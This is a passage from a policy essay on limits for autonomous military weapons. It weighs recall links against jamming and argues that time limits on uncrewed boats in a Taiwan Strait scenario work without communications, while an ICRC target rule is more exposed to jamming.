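The usual reply is that armed forces also want to be able to recall their weapons, because a commander may discover friendly ships in the area or receive news of a ceasefire. The US Navy added an abort option to Harpoon and a two-way link to its new anti-ship Tomahawk, and Russia sought more Starlink terminals after it lost satellite control of its boats. A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 also cites the ability to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended ways as an example of a suitable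 safeguard.

This reply is true but incomplete. A navy can pay for a link so that it can recall its missiles, and still want them to continue if the link fails. In the 1980s, the US Navy accepted an anti-ship Tomahawk with no link because its submarines needed to stay hidden.

A better reply is that many limits work without a communications link. Jamming can't extend a time limit, for example. If Taiwan launched its boats as an invasion fleet left port, a six-hour limit would cover the fleet's whole crossing of the strait, so the limit would barely weaken Taiwan's defense. China would also gain little by secretly giving its own boats 12 hours, which makes weak inspections easier to accept. The United States, Russia and Israel raised objections in September about duplication, unclear terms and surprises in battle, and none of these depends on jamming.

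Fear of jamming is a more serious obstacle to the ICRC's rule on targets. If Taiwan expected to lose contact with most of its weapons, letting them attack only warships would protect most of the ships carrying Chinese troops until they came close enough for soldiers ashore to pick targets themselves. This would give Taiwan a strong reason to reject or break the rule and China a strong reason to support it.
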